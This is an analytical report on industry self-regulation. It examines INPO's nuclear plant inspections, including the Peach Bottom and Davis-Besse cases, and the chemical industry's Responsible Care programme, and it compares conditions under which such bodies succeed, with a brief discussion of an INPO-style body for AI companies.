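Federal law also gives each operator a financial stake in the others' safety. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, explains that each operator buys private liability cover, which was $375 million in 2010. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators have to contribute. The limit in 2010 was about $112 million for each reactor they owned, so a company with ten reactors could have owed more than $1.1 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

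### How the inspections work

A team of 15 to 20 people inspects each plant about every two years, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The team includes INPO staff and people who work at other companies' plants. They watch crews handle emergencies in a simulator, examine maintenance and radiation protection, and assess how managers respond to problems. The standards, which INPO writes with the industry, often go beyond what the law requires.

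The team gives the plant's chief executive a list of faults, and INPO adds a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The public doesn't see the grades, but other chief executives hear the results at their annual conference, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose own plants it puts at risk. The next inspection team checks whether the company has fixed the faults.

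Members also send INPO reports of problems at their plants. As of 2007, they filed more than 2,000 a year, or 30 to 40 per power station. When one station found damage inside an emergency diesel generator, others could inspect theirs before they failed. INPO turns the most important incidents into recommendations that every member has to act on.

A separate board accredits each plant's training programmes. At most two of its five sitting members can come from power companies. In 2006 the board renewed accreditation for 148 of the 160 programmes it considered and put the other 12, at two stations, on probation for six months.

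If a company ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive appeals to the company's chief executive, then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to do this, but that suspension would limit the company's ability to get insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, reads the inspection reports, and the results affect what members pay, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Plant operators depend on NEIL, which gives it leverage over them, although they also own it.

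All this costs about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues. INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan from the industry. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits in 2025.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far peer pressure can go. In January 1988, Zack Pate, then INPO's president, described the plant's history in a letter to a board committee of its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

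INPO's inspectors reported declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later they gave it a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". Pate wrote again and went to Philadelphia to see him. The grade improved to a 4 after the October 1986 inspection.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down. According to Pate, the whistle-blowers were General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They had first told the company's managers, without success. People interviewed in the company's investigation said that operators played video games and threw paper balls, and that everyone in the control room was once asleep at the same time.

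Even then, the company treated the problem as one of bad operators and initially refused to let INPO read the interviews. In September 1987, almost six months after the shutdown, INPO rated the plant 5 again. In a letter, Pate called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but mainly blamed head office. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior officials at the NRC.

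Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC later proposed a record fine of $1.25 million (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The first reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the second until that December (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*).

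INPO had therefore identified a badly run plant more than two years before the shutdown, but low grades, private letters and personal visits did not fix it. Insurance didn't fix it either, although in November 1984 the company had authorised INPO to send its reports to NEIL. INPO's criticism seems to have helped bring down the company's leadership only once the plant was closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it.

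The government's milder measures had failed too. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 over a series of operator errors, and the NRC's senior official wrote to the chief executive. The NRC eventually closed the plant, which INPO had no power to do. But this is a single case, and it is famous because peer pressure failed. INPO may have turned around other plants without anyone outside the industry hearing about it.

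### How INPO and the NRC divide the work

The NRC licenses plants, sets binding rules and inspects for compliance. INPO looks more broadly at how well a company runs its plant. The two have a written agreement to coordinate their work. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, accepts INPO-managed accreditation as a way to meet its training rules, and can send staff to watch an INPO inspection if the plant's owner agrees. If INPO discovers a breach that the owner must report by law, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out.

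The arrangement depends on INPO and the NRC keeping to their roles. In a letter to the NRC, INPO objected that the agency was using performance figures to compare plants and pressure their owners. INPO had developed such figures with the industry to help plants improve. If a bad figure also prompts the regulator to step in, managers have less reason to be candid about it.

The opposite danger is that the government will rely on INPO too much. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). He has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer NRC inspections.

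That argument is weaker for companies outside INPO. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, and an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they haven't seen what INPO could do for them. If they stay out while the NRC cuts its inspections, the least experienced operators could get the least oversight. Insurers, which use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, may push these companies to join.

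### What improved after 1980

INPO's figures for the typical American reactor improved greatly. A *scram* is an automatic emergency shutdown, which strains a plant's equipment and is a sign that something has gone wrong. The capability factor is the percentage of its maximum output that a plant can supply. The radiation figures give the combined dose of all workers at a reactor, and cover only boiling-water reactors, one of the two types in the United States.

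| Industry median | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrams per 7,000 hours of operation | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Workers' radiation dose (man-rem per reactor per year) | 859 | 723 | 446 | 256 | 129 |
| Capability factor | 62.7% | 68.7% | 71.7% | 82.6% | 90.4% |

Government figures also show an improvement. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that scrams fell from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007. The median capability factor had passed 93 per cent by the end of 2024. Scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO and the industry took steps to reverse the rise.

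Operators can't easily hide a scram, because the electricity grid loses the reactor's output. But scrams and radiation doses measure how smoothly a plant runs and are only indirect evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. INPO also sets industry targets for both, which gives managers a reason to improve these figures in particular.

### What else could explain the improvement?

Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules and enforcement after Three Mile Island, and those changes affected every plant at about the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements that opposed nuclear plants, and credits the accident with increasing regulation and enforcement. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists other explanations, including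 the use of risk estimates to direct effort where it was most needed. Many reactors were new in the early 1980s, and their crews would probably have made fewer mistakes with practice.

Foreign reactors don't show whether American plants would have improved without INPO. Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement?* (2000) reports that operators around the world improved for several years on scrams, radiation and capability before progress slowed. But those figures come from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, a global version of INPO, so the foreign plants had peer inspection too.

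Electricity deregulation came too late to explain most of the fall in scrams. The median fell by 88 per cent between 1980 and 1995, when state regulators still generally set a power company's prices to cover its costs. From the late 1990s, some states opened electricity generation to competition, and companies sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. Deregulation could still explain part of the later rise in capability.

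Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Critics had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, but safety improved. The 2013 version of the study estimated that a sale led to:

- 17 per cent fewer scrams and other unplanned changes in power
- 46 per cent fewer fires
- 35 per cent fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC
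- a 25 per cent lower total radiation dose for workers

These estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. But the two groups had similar safety records before the sales and had been improving at similar rates, so buyers do not seem to have simply picked the safer plants.

All the plants belonged to INPO before and after the sales, so INPO membership can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that an independent producer loses income when a reactor is idle, while a company with regulated prices could often pass the cost on to its customers. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram (a rapid reactor shutdown) costs about $10 million. Much of what INPO asks for therefore also makes a plant more profitable. The further improvement under new owners suggests that peer inspection worked better when owners had more to gain from following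 its advice, and that it had not achieved all the improvements it could have under the old owners.

### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure water at that spot. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture and told every other plant to study the case.

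INPO acknowledged in its 2007 report that leaks of this kind had occurred at other plants since the early 1980s and that some had corroded important parts of the cooling system. INPO and the NRC had both increased their oversight in response, but not enough to prevent the damage at Davis-Besse. INPO began in-depth inspections devoted to the problem only in 2003. Allen Stanford's fraud was a similar case, in which two overseers had warnings and neither acted on them well enough.

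INPO's grades did not reflect the danger either. INPO reported in September 2007 that no plant had received a 5, the worst grade, for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse cannot have received one in the years just before the damage was discovered, even though its safety margin was plainly much reduced. At Peach Bottom, INPO's inspectors recognised a bad plant but couldn't make it improve, whereas at Davis-Besse they failed to convey how serious the problem was.

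### Why secrecy and luck make the record hard to judge

INPO argues that plant staff will speak frankly to inspectors only if what they say stays private. This is plausible, since an operator's admission of a mistake could otherwise be used as evidence in a lawsuit. But secrecy kept people living near Peach Bottom in 1986 from finding out that the plant had the lowest possible grade. It also prevents outside researchers from checking whether low grades predict accidents, or whether plants improve faster after receiving one. The published totals reveal little about progress, because INPO has raised its standards over the years while the number of plants with a 1 or a 2, the top two grades, has stayed fairly constant.

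The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 100 reactors run for 45 years, a total of 4,500 reactor-years, and each has the same small chance *r* of a serious accident in any year. Then

chance of no accident = (1 − *r*)^4,500.

If *r* is 1 in 5,000, the chance of no accident in the 45 years is about 41 per cent. If peer inspection halves the risk to 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to about 64 per cent. A clean record would be unsurprising in either case, so it can't show whether inspection halved the risk. But it is strong evidence against a much higher risk. At 1 in 500, the chance of a clean record would be about 1 in 8,000.

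The industry prefers to rely on models of how accidents happen. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, reports that risk in the NRC's models fell by a factor of three to seven as equipment became more reliable and disturbances became rarer. This is better evidence than the lack of accidents, because the models use the many small failures that do occur. But a model can leave out risks that nobody has noticed, such as a cavity forming in a reactor lid.

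### The case for an AI version of INPO

In September 2026 David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies should copy INPO. Victor disclosed that he sits on INPO's independent advisory board. He sees its role as learning about new risks, as distinct from imposing rules and penalties. He thinks the people who build AI are best placed to inspect it, because reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. He would start with a few large companies in the United States and expand from there.

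Victor credits INPO with making nuclear power both safer and more profitable, but he doesn't weigh other possible causes. He is less sure the model would work for AI, because companies are unlikely to lend one another their best engineers or expose their trade secrets. He suggests hiring permanent, well-paid inspectors instead. That might secure the expertise, but it would lose part of INPO's method, in which engineers on loan take what they learn back to their own plants and inspect companies whose staff may later inspect theirs.

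Trout also accepts that industries regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will do it more harshly, and he thinks the American government can no longer make that threat credible for AI. Peach Bottom suggests that the lack of a credible threat is a serious problem, because the plant's managers resisted INPO for years and the NRC had to close it. Trout's proposed compulsory insurance would add another source of pressure, ideally through a single mutual insurer, like NEIL, that covers a few large AI developers.

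## Did the chemical industry's safety pledge change its conduct?

The chemical industry began to regulate itself after an accident at one company made the public lose trust in all of them, much as the nuclear operators had done. But the companies in its programme, Responsible Care, did not inspect one another's plants, and for about the first 15 years each American member graded itself.

Canadian chemical producers introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the industry had adopted versions of it in 45 countries, according to a case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Members of the American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, approved it in October 1989, nearly five years after the Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell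 from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

### Rules about procedures

Every firm in the association had to take part, and in the late 1990s its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. They accepted ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution, explosions, transport and emergency plans for people living nearby. The codes listed more than 100 practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much. King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices.

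Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this, because it limits how far competitors can jointly punish one another. Instead, the association held thousands of meetings a year where leading firms could put pressure on laggards.

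### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested whether that was enough by following 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 chemical firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

The emissions figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of the toxic chemicals that plants release. Some of these are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted 246 of them by toxicity:

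weighted emissions = sum of (pounds of each chemical released ÷ its reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

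Firms that joined tended to be large and well known, as expected, since such firms had a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to be dirtier than other firms in their sector, which fits the theory of adverse selection. But King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty firms joined in large numbers later or that clean ones left.

After the programme began, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also compared how fast weighted emissions fell before and after 1990. The table shows the change in the yearly rate of reduction, in percentage points.

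| | Non-members | Members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing firms | +10.8 | +1.7 | −9.1 |
| Comparing plants | +13.1 | +5.7 | −7.4 |

Non-members sped up their emissions cuts more than members, who may have hardly sped up at all. The industry's total doesn't show this difference, only that weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

These figures don't establish that joining made firms dirtier. The data cover only three years before the programme, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, membership was still associated with worse scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the study, so this comparison relied on few cases. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme might have helped by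 drawing attention to the firms outside it, which would make those firms a poor benchmark.

### A second look at pollution

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox's earlier study had not properly accounted for which firms join. If firms that find pollution hard to cut join to learn from others, a simple comparison of members and non-members makes the programme look worse than it is. They also distrusted the figures King and Lenox had used to track plants' output, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80, depending on how it had understood the question.

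Their solution relies on companies normally enrolling all their plants at once. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, meeting the programme's pollution code becomes cheaper for Dow, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Researchers can use such variation to estimate how membership affects a plant's pollution.

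The method fails if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana in some other way. Dow might take cleaner methods from one plant to the other, which would make the programme look more effective than it was, or move its dirtiest work to Louisiana, which would make membership look harmful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed that plants did not share cleaner methods, and used statistical tests to check.

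An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no sign that membership reduced pollution. In some of its estimates, members' plants emitted 7 to 9 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than equivalent plants outside the programme. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. For comparison, pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year.

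In the early version's raw figures, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants and by only 2.6 per cent at the others. The finding against members therefore depends on the adjustments, including one for how much a plant had polluted before. That adjustment is reasonable, since King and Lenox found that dirty firms generally improve faster, and members started out dirtier. But the size of any harm remains in doubt. The safer conclusion is that neither study found a benefit after adjusting for the differences between firms.

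If members did pollute more, they may have used the programme to deflect criticism. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because a company accused of damaging the environment can say that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders may then press it less.

### Fewer accidents, but how many fewer?

The same two economists found a much more favourable effect on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. The study counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

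Members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to the economists' presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The programme shows a benefit only when members' accidents are compared with a modelled estimate of how many they would have had outside it. The table gives the model's estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

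| | Without the programme | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Accidents linked to the codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |

The second row is a subset of the first, so at least one of the two estimates, 6.70 and 4.31, must be well off. That is not surprising with only 304 accidents to study. The main result was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard, and the estimated reduction in fatal accidents was not significant.

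When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. Adding this to members' actual rate to estimate their rate without the programme implies a reduction of roughly 30 per cent. They value this smaller benefit at $180 million a year, so the programme could have been well worth having even if its effect was far below the headline figure.

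### Why might safety improve but not pollution?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the difference lies in what companies stood to gain. An explosion can wreck a company's plant, kill its workers and raise its insurance and legal costs. Managers can reduce that risk fairly cheaply by paying more attention to safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals in the federal inventory, so a company might gain little from the expense.

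DeMarzo and colleagues' model similarly predicts that members do more about harms they share. Secrecy is a less likely explanation, because the government published each plant's toxic releases, so outsiders could see which companies were doing badly.

The difference in method probably explains part of the gap. To predict which companies would join, the accident study used the share of a company's toxic releases that federal law would force it to cut anyway. This method works only if cutting those releases doesn't also make a plant safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that it doesn't, since companies typically burn or absorb the gases just before they leave the plant, while preventing explosions means controlling heat and pressure inside it.

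But method probably doesn't fully explain why the two results point in different directions, because matching, which doesn't depend on that argument, also favoured members. Self-interest seems the better explanation. The evidence is too weak to say how far apart the results are.

### Did outside audits help?

In 2002 the Duke Chronicle, Michael Lenox's university newspaper, asked the association about his findings. Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Andrew King later wrote that, according to a federal report, his and Lenox's research had played a direct role in improving Responsible Care (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

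The association also had reason to act because companies were getting less and less credit for promising what the law already required. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that government rules covered 13 per cent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002.

The association had offered voluntary peer reviews since 1996. From 2005 it required third-party certification, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited auditors visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and the member must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting and pursuing goals, but they don't hold it to any particular level of emissions.

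Vidovic and her colleagues compared changes in emissions after 2005 at members' plants with those at other chemical plants. The published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied a similar method to 1,136 plants and found no significant change in the frequency or severity of accidents.

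The accident result is less informative than the one on emissions. If accidents were about as common as in the earlier study, Li and colleagues had fewer than 170 accidents to study, so they could have missed a useful improvement. Both studies also end only three years after the deadline for the first audits, and a company may take longer than that to replace equipment in response to an audit.

Still, audits of procedures may not change emissions much. The association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and the evidence on that standard is mixed. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which certified plants cut pollution more than others, and another that found no link between certification and reductions.

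### The association's figures and the government's retreat

The association now publishes results for its members as a group. The figures below start in 2017 and come from the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) and *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

| Measure | Change since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Employees' injuries and illnesses (rate) | −26% |
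| Contractors' injuries and illnesses (rate) | −11% |
| Most serious class of leaks, fires and similar events | −24% |
| Hazardous air pollutants | −6% |
| Sulphur oxides, relative to output | −39% |

The association also describes its members as five times safer than manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical business overall (American Chemistry Council, *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate*, 2026). These comparisons don't adjust for company size or type of work. The injury rate is a poor measure of the risk of another Bhopal, because it mostly reflects everyday accidents.

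Accidents have been falling outside the programme too. Since 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to have accident-prevention plans. Reportable accidents at all these plants, including non-members', fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*.

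The EPA cites that decline as a reason to relax its rules. In 2017 it required some plants to hire outside auditors, but it cancelled the requirement in 2019, before any plant had to comply (Mondaq, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*). It adopted a similar requirement in 2024, to take effect in May 2027. In February 2026 it proposed either dropping the audits again or limiting them to plants with two reportable accidents in five years (National Law Review, *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)*, 2026). But the decline from 147 to 81 is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show whether audits would have prevented any of the 81.

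Other federal rules are loosening. President Trump has exempted more than 70 petrochemical plants from a 2024 limit on toxic air pollution for up to two years (Grist, *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled*). In October 2026 the EPA gave plants near water three more years, until June 2030, to prepare plans for their worst possible chemical spills (National Law Review, *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements*, 2026). The air pollution exemptions could test the pledge better than the association's totals do. If members' exempt plants kept cutting toxic emissions while similar plants owned by non-members stopped, it would be hard to credit the law for the members' cuts.

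### How the design compares with nuclear power's

Every American reactor operator belongs to INPO, but only about one chemical firm in ten belonged to Responsible Care in 1996. INPO sends experienced operators to watch crews at work, while chemical companies at first assessed themselves and now hire auditors to check their management systems. Both schemes count on chief executives to shame one another. But a bad INPO inspection can also raise a plant's insurance costs, and the NRC can shut the plant down. A chemical company could keep making chemicals after the association expelled it, and as of 2013 Vidovic and colleagues knew of no company expelled for breaking the rules.

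## Which conditions separate the bodies that worked from those that did not?

INPO and Responsible Care differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Researchers have tried to address this by pooling evidence from many schemes, most of them environmental.

### What studies of many schemes found

In *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity, assembled one of the largest collections of voluntary schemes. Researchers searched the web and found enough information to grade 161 schemes, nearly all in rich countries. They scored each scheme 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to three questions: whether it met its targets, whether the targets were ambitious, and how much of the industry took part.

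A scheme needs all three to have much effect. Suppose a government wants an industry to cut a pollutant by 20 per cent, and a voluntary scheme adopts that target. If half the firms join, and four in five of those comply while the others do nothing, the industry's emissions fall by

0.5 × 0.8 × 20% = 8%.

The scheme could truthfully announce that 80 per cent of its members had met the target.

The RSPB's researchers gave 82 per cent of the schemes a 0 on at least one question. Of the schemes they could grade on each question, 64 per cent did badly on meeting targets, 78 per cent on ambition and 57 per cent on participation. Among schemes that ran alongside related laws or taxes, or under a credible threat of regulation, 34 per cent got no 0s on the questions the researchers could grade, compared with 8 per cent of the rest.

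That gap is large, but "the rest" includes schemes for which the researchers had no information about threats or related laws. They also graded 42 per cent of schemes on only one question, which makes a 0 easier to avoid. Some figures came from the industries themselves, and the researchers could rarely tell whether a scheme had caused the changes they recorded. RSPB also had some interest in the result, because it favours strong environmental laws.

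Other reviews compare participants with non-participants. According to RSPB, Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled nine studies of American voluntary environmental programmes and found that participants did not improve significantly more than other firms. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, concluded that the detectable effects of such programmes were usually small, and that the most effective programmes operated under community pressure and the threat of regulation. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 studies of certification for products such as timber and coffee. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found a benefit.

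A small average effect could hide a few good programmes among many useless ones. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by pooling 103 studies of 23 programmes. It found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve members' environmental and financial performance. This is the best evidence that design matters. But strict programmes may attract firms that were going to improve anyway, and pooling studies can't remove a selection effect that the original researchers missed.

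Penalties may influence which firms join a programme. *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes to see whether they attracted the more polluting firms. Drawing on this work and his studies of the chemical industry, Lenox argues that a trade association's programme is only as effective as its sanctions.

Government inspection seems to affect whether firms keep their promises to regulate themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to look for their own violations and report them. Plants were more likely to follow through if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties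 or had a poor compliance record.

That need not contradict RSPB's finding about threats, because the threats differ. RSPB counted the threat of a new law for a whole industry, while Short and Toffel studied threats to punish particular plants. A plant that volunteers only when it is about to be fined may mainly want to placate the regulator.

A companion study by Toffel and Short, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average, and that regulators then watched them less. It found strong evidence of the drop in releases among plants with clean records, but none among plants with worse records. A regulator that relaxes inspections for every plant that makes the commitment therefore risks relaxing them at the plants where it is least likely to reduce pollution.

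### Six conditions against eight cases

The pooled studies contain little evidence about chokepoints or about rules that threaten an industry's income. The table below compares the eight cases described so far on six possible conditions. The NCAA's row covers athletes' safety, not pay, because its limits on pay mainly served the colleges.

| Case | Can outsiders or inspectors see the harm and trace it? | Does a chokepoint compel firms to take part? | Is the checker independent? | Is there a credible backstop? | Does the rule spare the main source of revenue? | Are there few firms with a shared reputation? | Record |
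|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Partly | Yes, by law | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Mixed |
| IIHS | Yes | Not needed | Yes | No | Mostly | Few firms, separate reputations | Safer cars |
| ESRB | Yes | Yes | Partly | At first | Age checks yes, loot boxes no | Partly | Good on age checks, weaker on loot boxes |
| Do Not Track | No | No | No checker | Weak | No | No | Failed |
| NCAA (safety) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly | No | Weak |
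| Forest certification | Partly | In some markets | Partly | Rarely | No | No | Some benefit in Chile, unclear elsewhere |
| INPO | Yes, inspectors can | Yes, through insurance | No, peers inspect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plants improved, cause uncertain |
| Responsible Care | Yes | No | Not at first | Partly | Mostly for safety, less for pollution | Shared reputation, many firms | Probably fewer accidents, no clear cut in pollution |

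Several of these entries are debatable. Someone who thinks FINRA's professional staff are independent of its members, for example, would change "partly" to "yes".

### Is it enough to see the harm?

The highway institute and the game ratings met the first condition, but Do Not Track, which failed, did not meet it because users couldn't tell which companies ignored it.

But public information helps only if someone is willing and able to use it against the firm. Training deaths in college football and toxic releases from chemical plants were also public, and the NCAA and Responsible Care made little progress in reducing either.

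This condition also conflicts with the idea that a shared reputation makes firms police one another. As Lenox points out, if activists can tell clean firms from dirty ones, each firm has its own reason to clean up and doesn't need a joint scheme. Nuclear power met both conditions because inspectors and other chief executives could tell the plants apart, while the public largely couldn't.

### Who must join, and who checks?

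Whether a body had a chokepoint separates the successes from the failures fairly well. FINRA, the ESRB and INPO had one, while Do Not Track and Responsible Care did not. The NCAA is an exception because it had a chokepoint but used it mainly against payments to players. The highway institute is another, because it worked without a chokepoint, as it doesn't need carmakers to take part.

A chokepoint makes firms join and gives penalties some force, but it doesn't determine what the rules are for. Do Not Track would have needed both a chokepoint and someone to detect violations.

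The evidence for using an independent checker comes mostly from the highway institute and from the early years of Responsible Care, when companies graded themselves. INPO is an exception because it relies on peers, and Responsible Care's later switch to outside auditors had no discernible effect.

Formal independence may matter less than what checkers stand to lose by being lenient. A nuclear engineer who overlooks a fault at another company's plant leaves their own employer exposed to the consequences of an accident there. An auditor hired by a forest owner is formally more independent than that engineer but has less reason to report problems, because being strict could lose them the client.

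### Backstops and revenue

The condition with the most support from the pooled studies is a credible threat that government will step in if self-regulation fails, and several cases fit. A Senate bill preceded the game ratings, and the NRC closed Peach Bottom after years of private warnings from INPO had failed. No regulator had the authority to impose Do Not Track on everyone.

The highway institute again did well without a government backstop. Shops' age checks on games also held up, at least for a year, after the Supreme Court ruled out state bans on selling violent games to minors. FINRA had the SEC behind it, but both failed to stop Allen Stanford's fraud. A regulator has to notice a problem before it can step in, which is perhaps why Short and Toffel found that close inspection mattered.

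Industries also seem to resist rules that threaten their main source of income. Age checks cost game publishers little and worked well, while the ESRB hasn't let loot boxes raise a game's age rating. Advertisers abandoned Do Not Track when it looked likely to affect a large share of users. Nuclear operators, by contrast, earned more when their reactors stopped shutting down unexpectedly.

Chile's timber companies are the main exception. Those with the FSC label appear to have slowed a profitable kind of clearing, but because of pressure from American buyers, they also stood to lose by refusing. The NCAA is an exception too, because it moved slowly on safer training even though this would hardly have threatened its television income. Success probably depends on whether a firm loses more by obeying than by refusing, and revenue is only part of what it can lose.

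### Does a shared reputation help?

INPO is the clearest case of a few firms that feared one another's mistakes. Responsible Care also grew out of a shared bad reputation, but in an industry with many more firms. FINRA polices thousands of firms whose reputations are much less closely tied, so self-regulation can work in a large industry if the law compels membership. The highway institute works by separating carmakers' reputations, since Volvo gained from a test that its rivals failed.

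A shared reputation may better explain why bodies start than whether they work. In a chapter for the National Academies, Jennifer Nash observes that a trade association risks driving members away by regulating them, because firms can get many of the benefits of its lobbying without joining. Associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe.

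### Why eight cases can't settle it

Eight chosen cases cannot establish what made these bodies succeed or fail. Even if each condition were either present or absent, six conditions would give 64 combinations, and these cases cover at most eight. The conditions also tend to occur together. INPO had a chokepoint, a backstop, a small membership and a financial reason to improve, so we can't tell from its record how it would have done without one of them.

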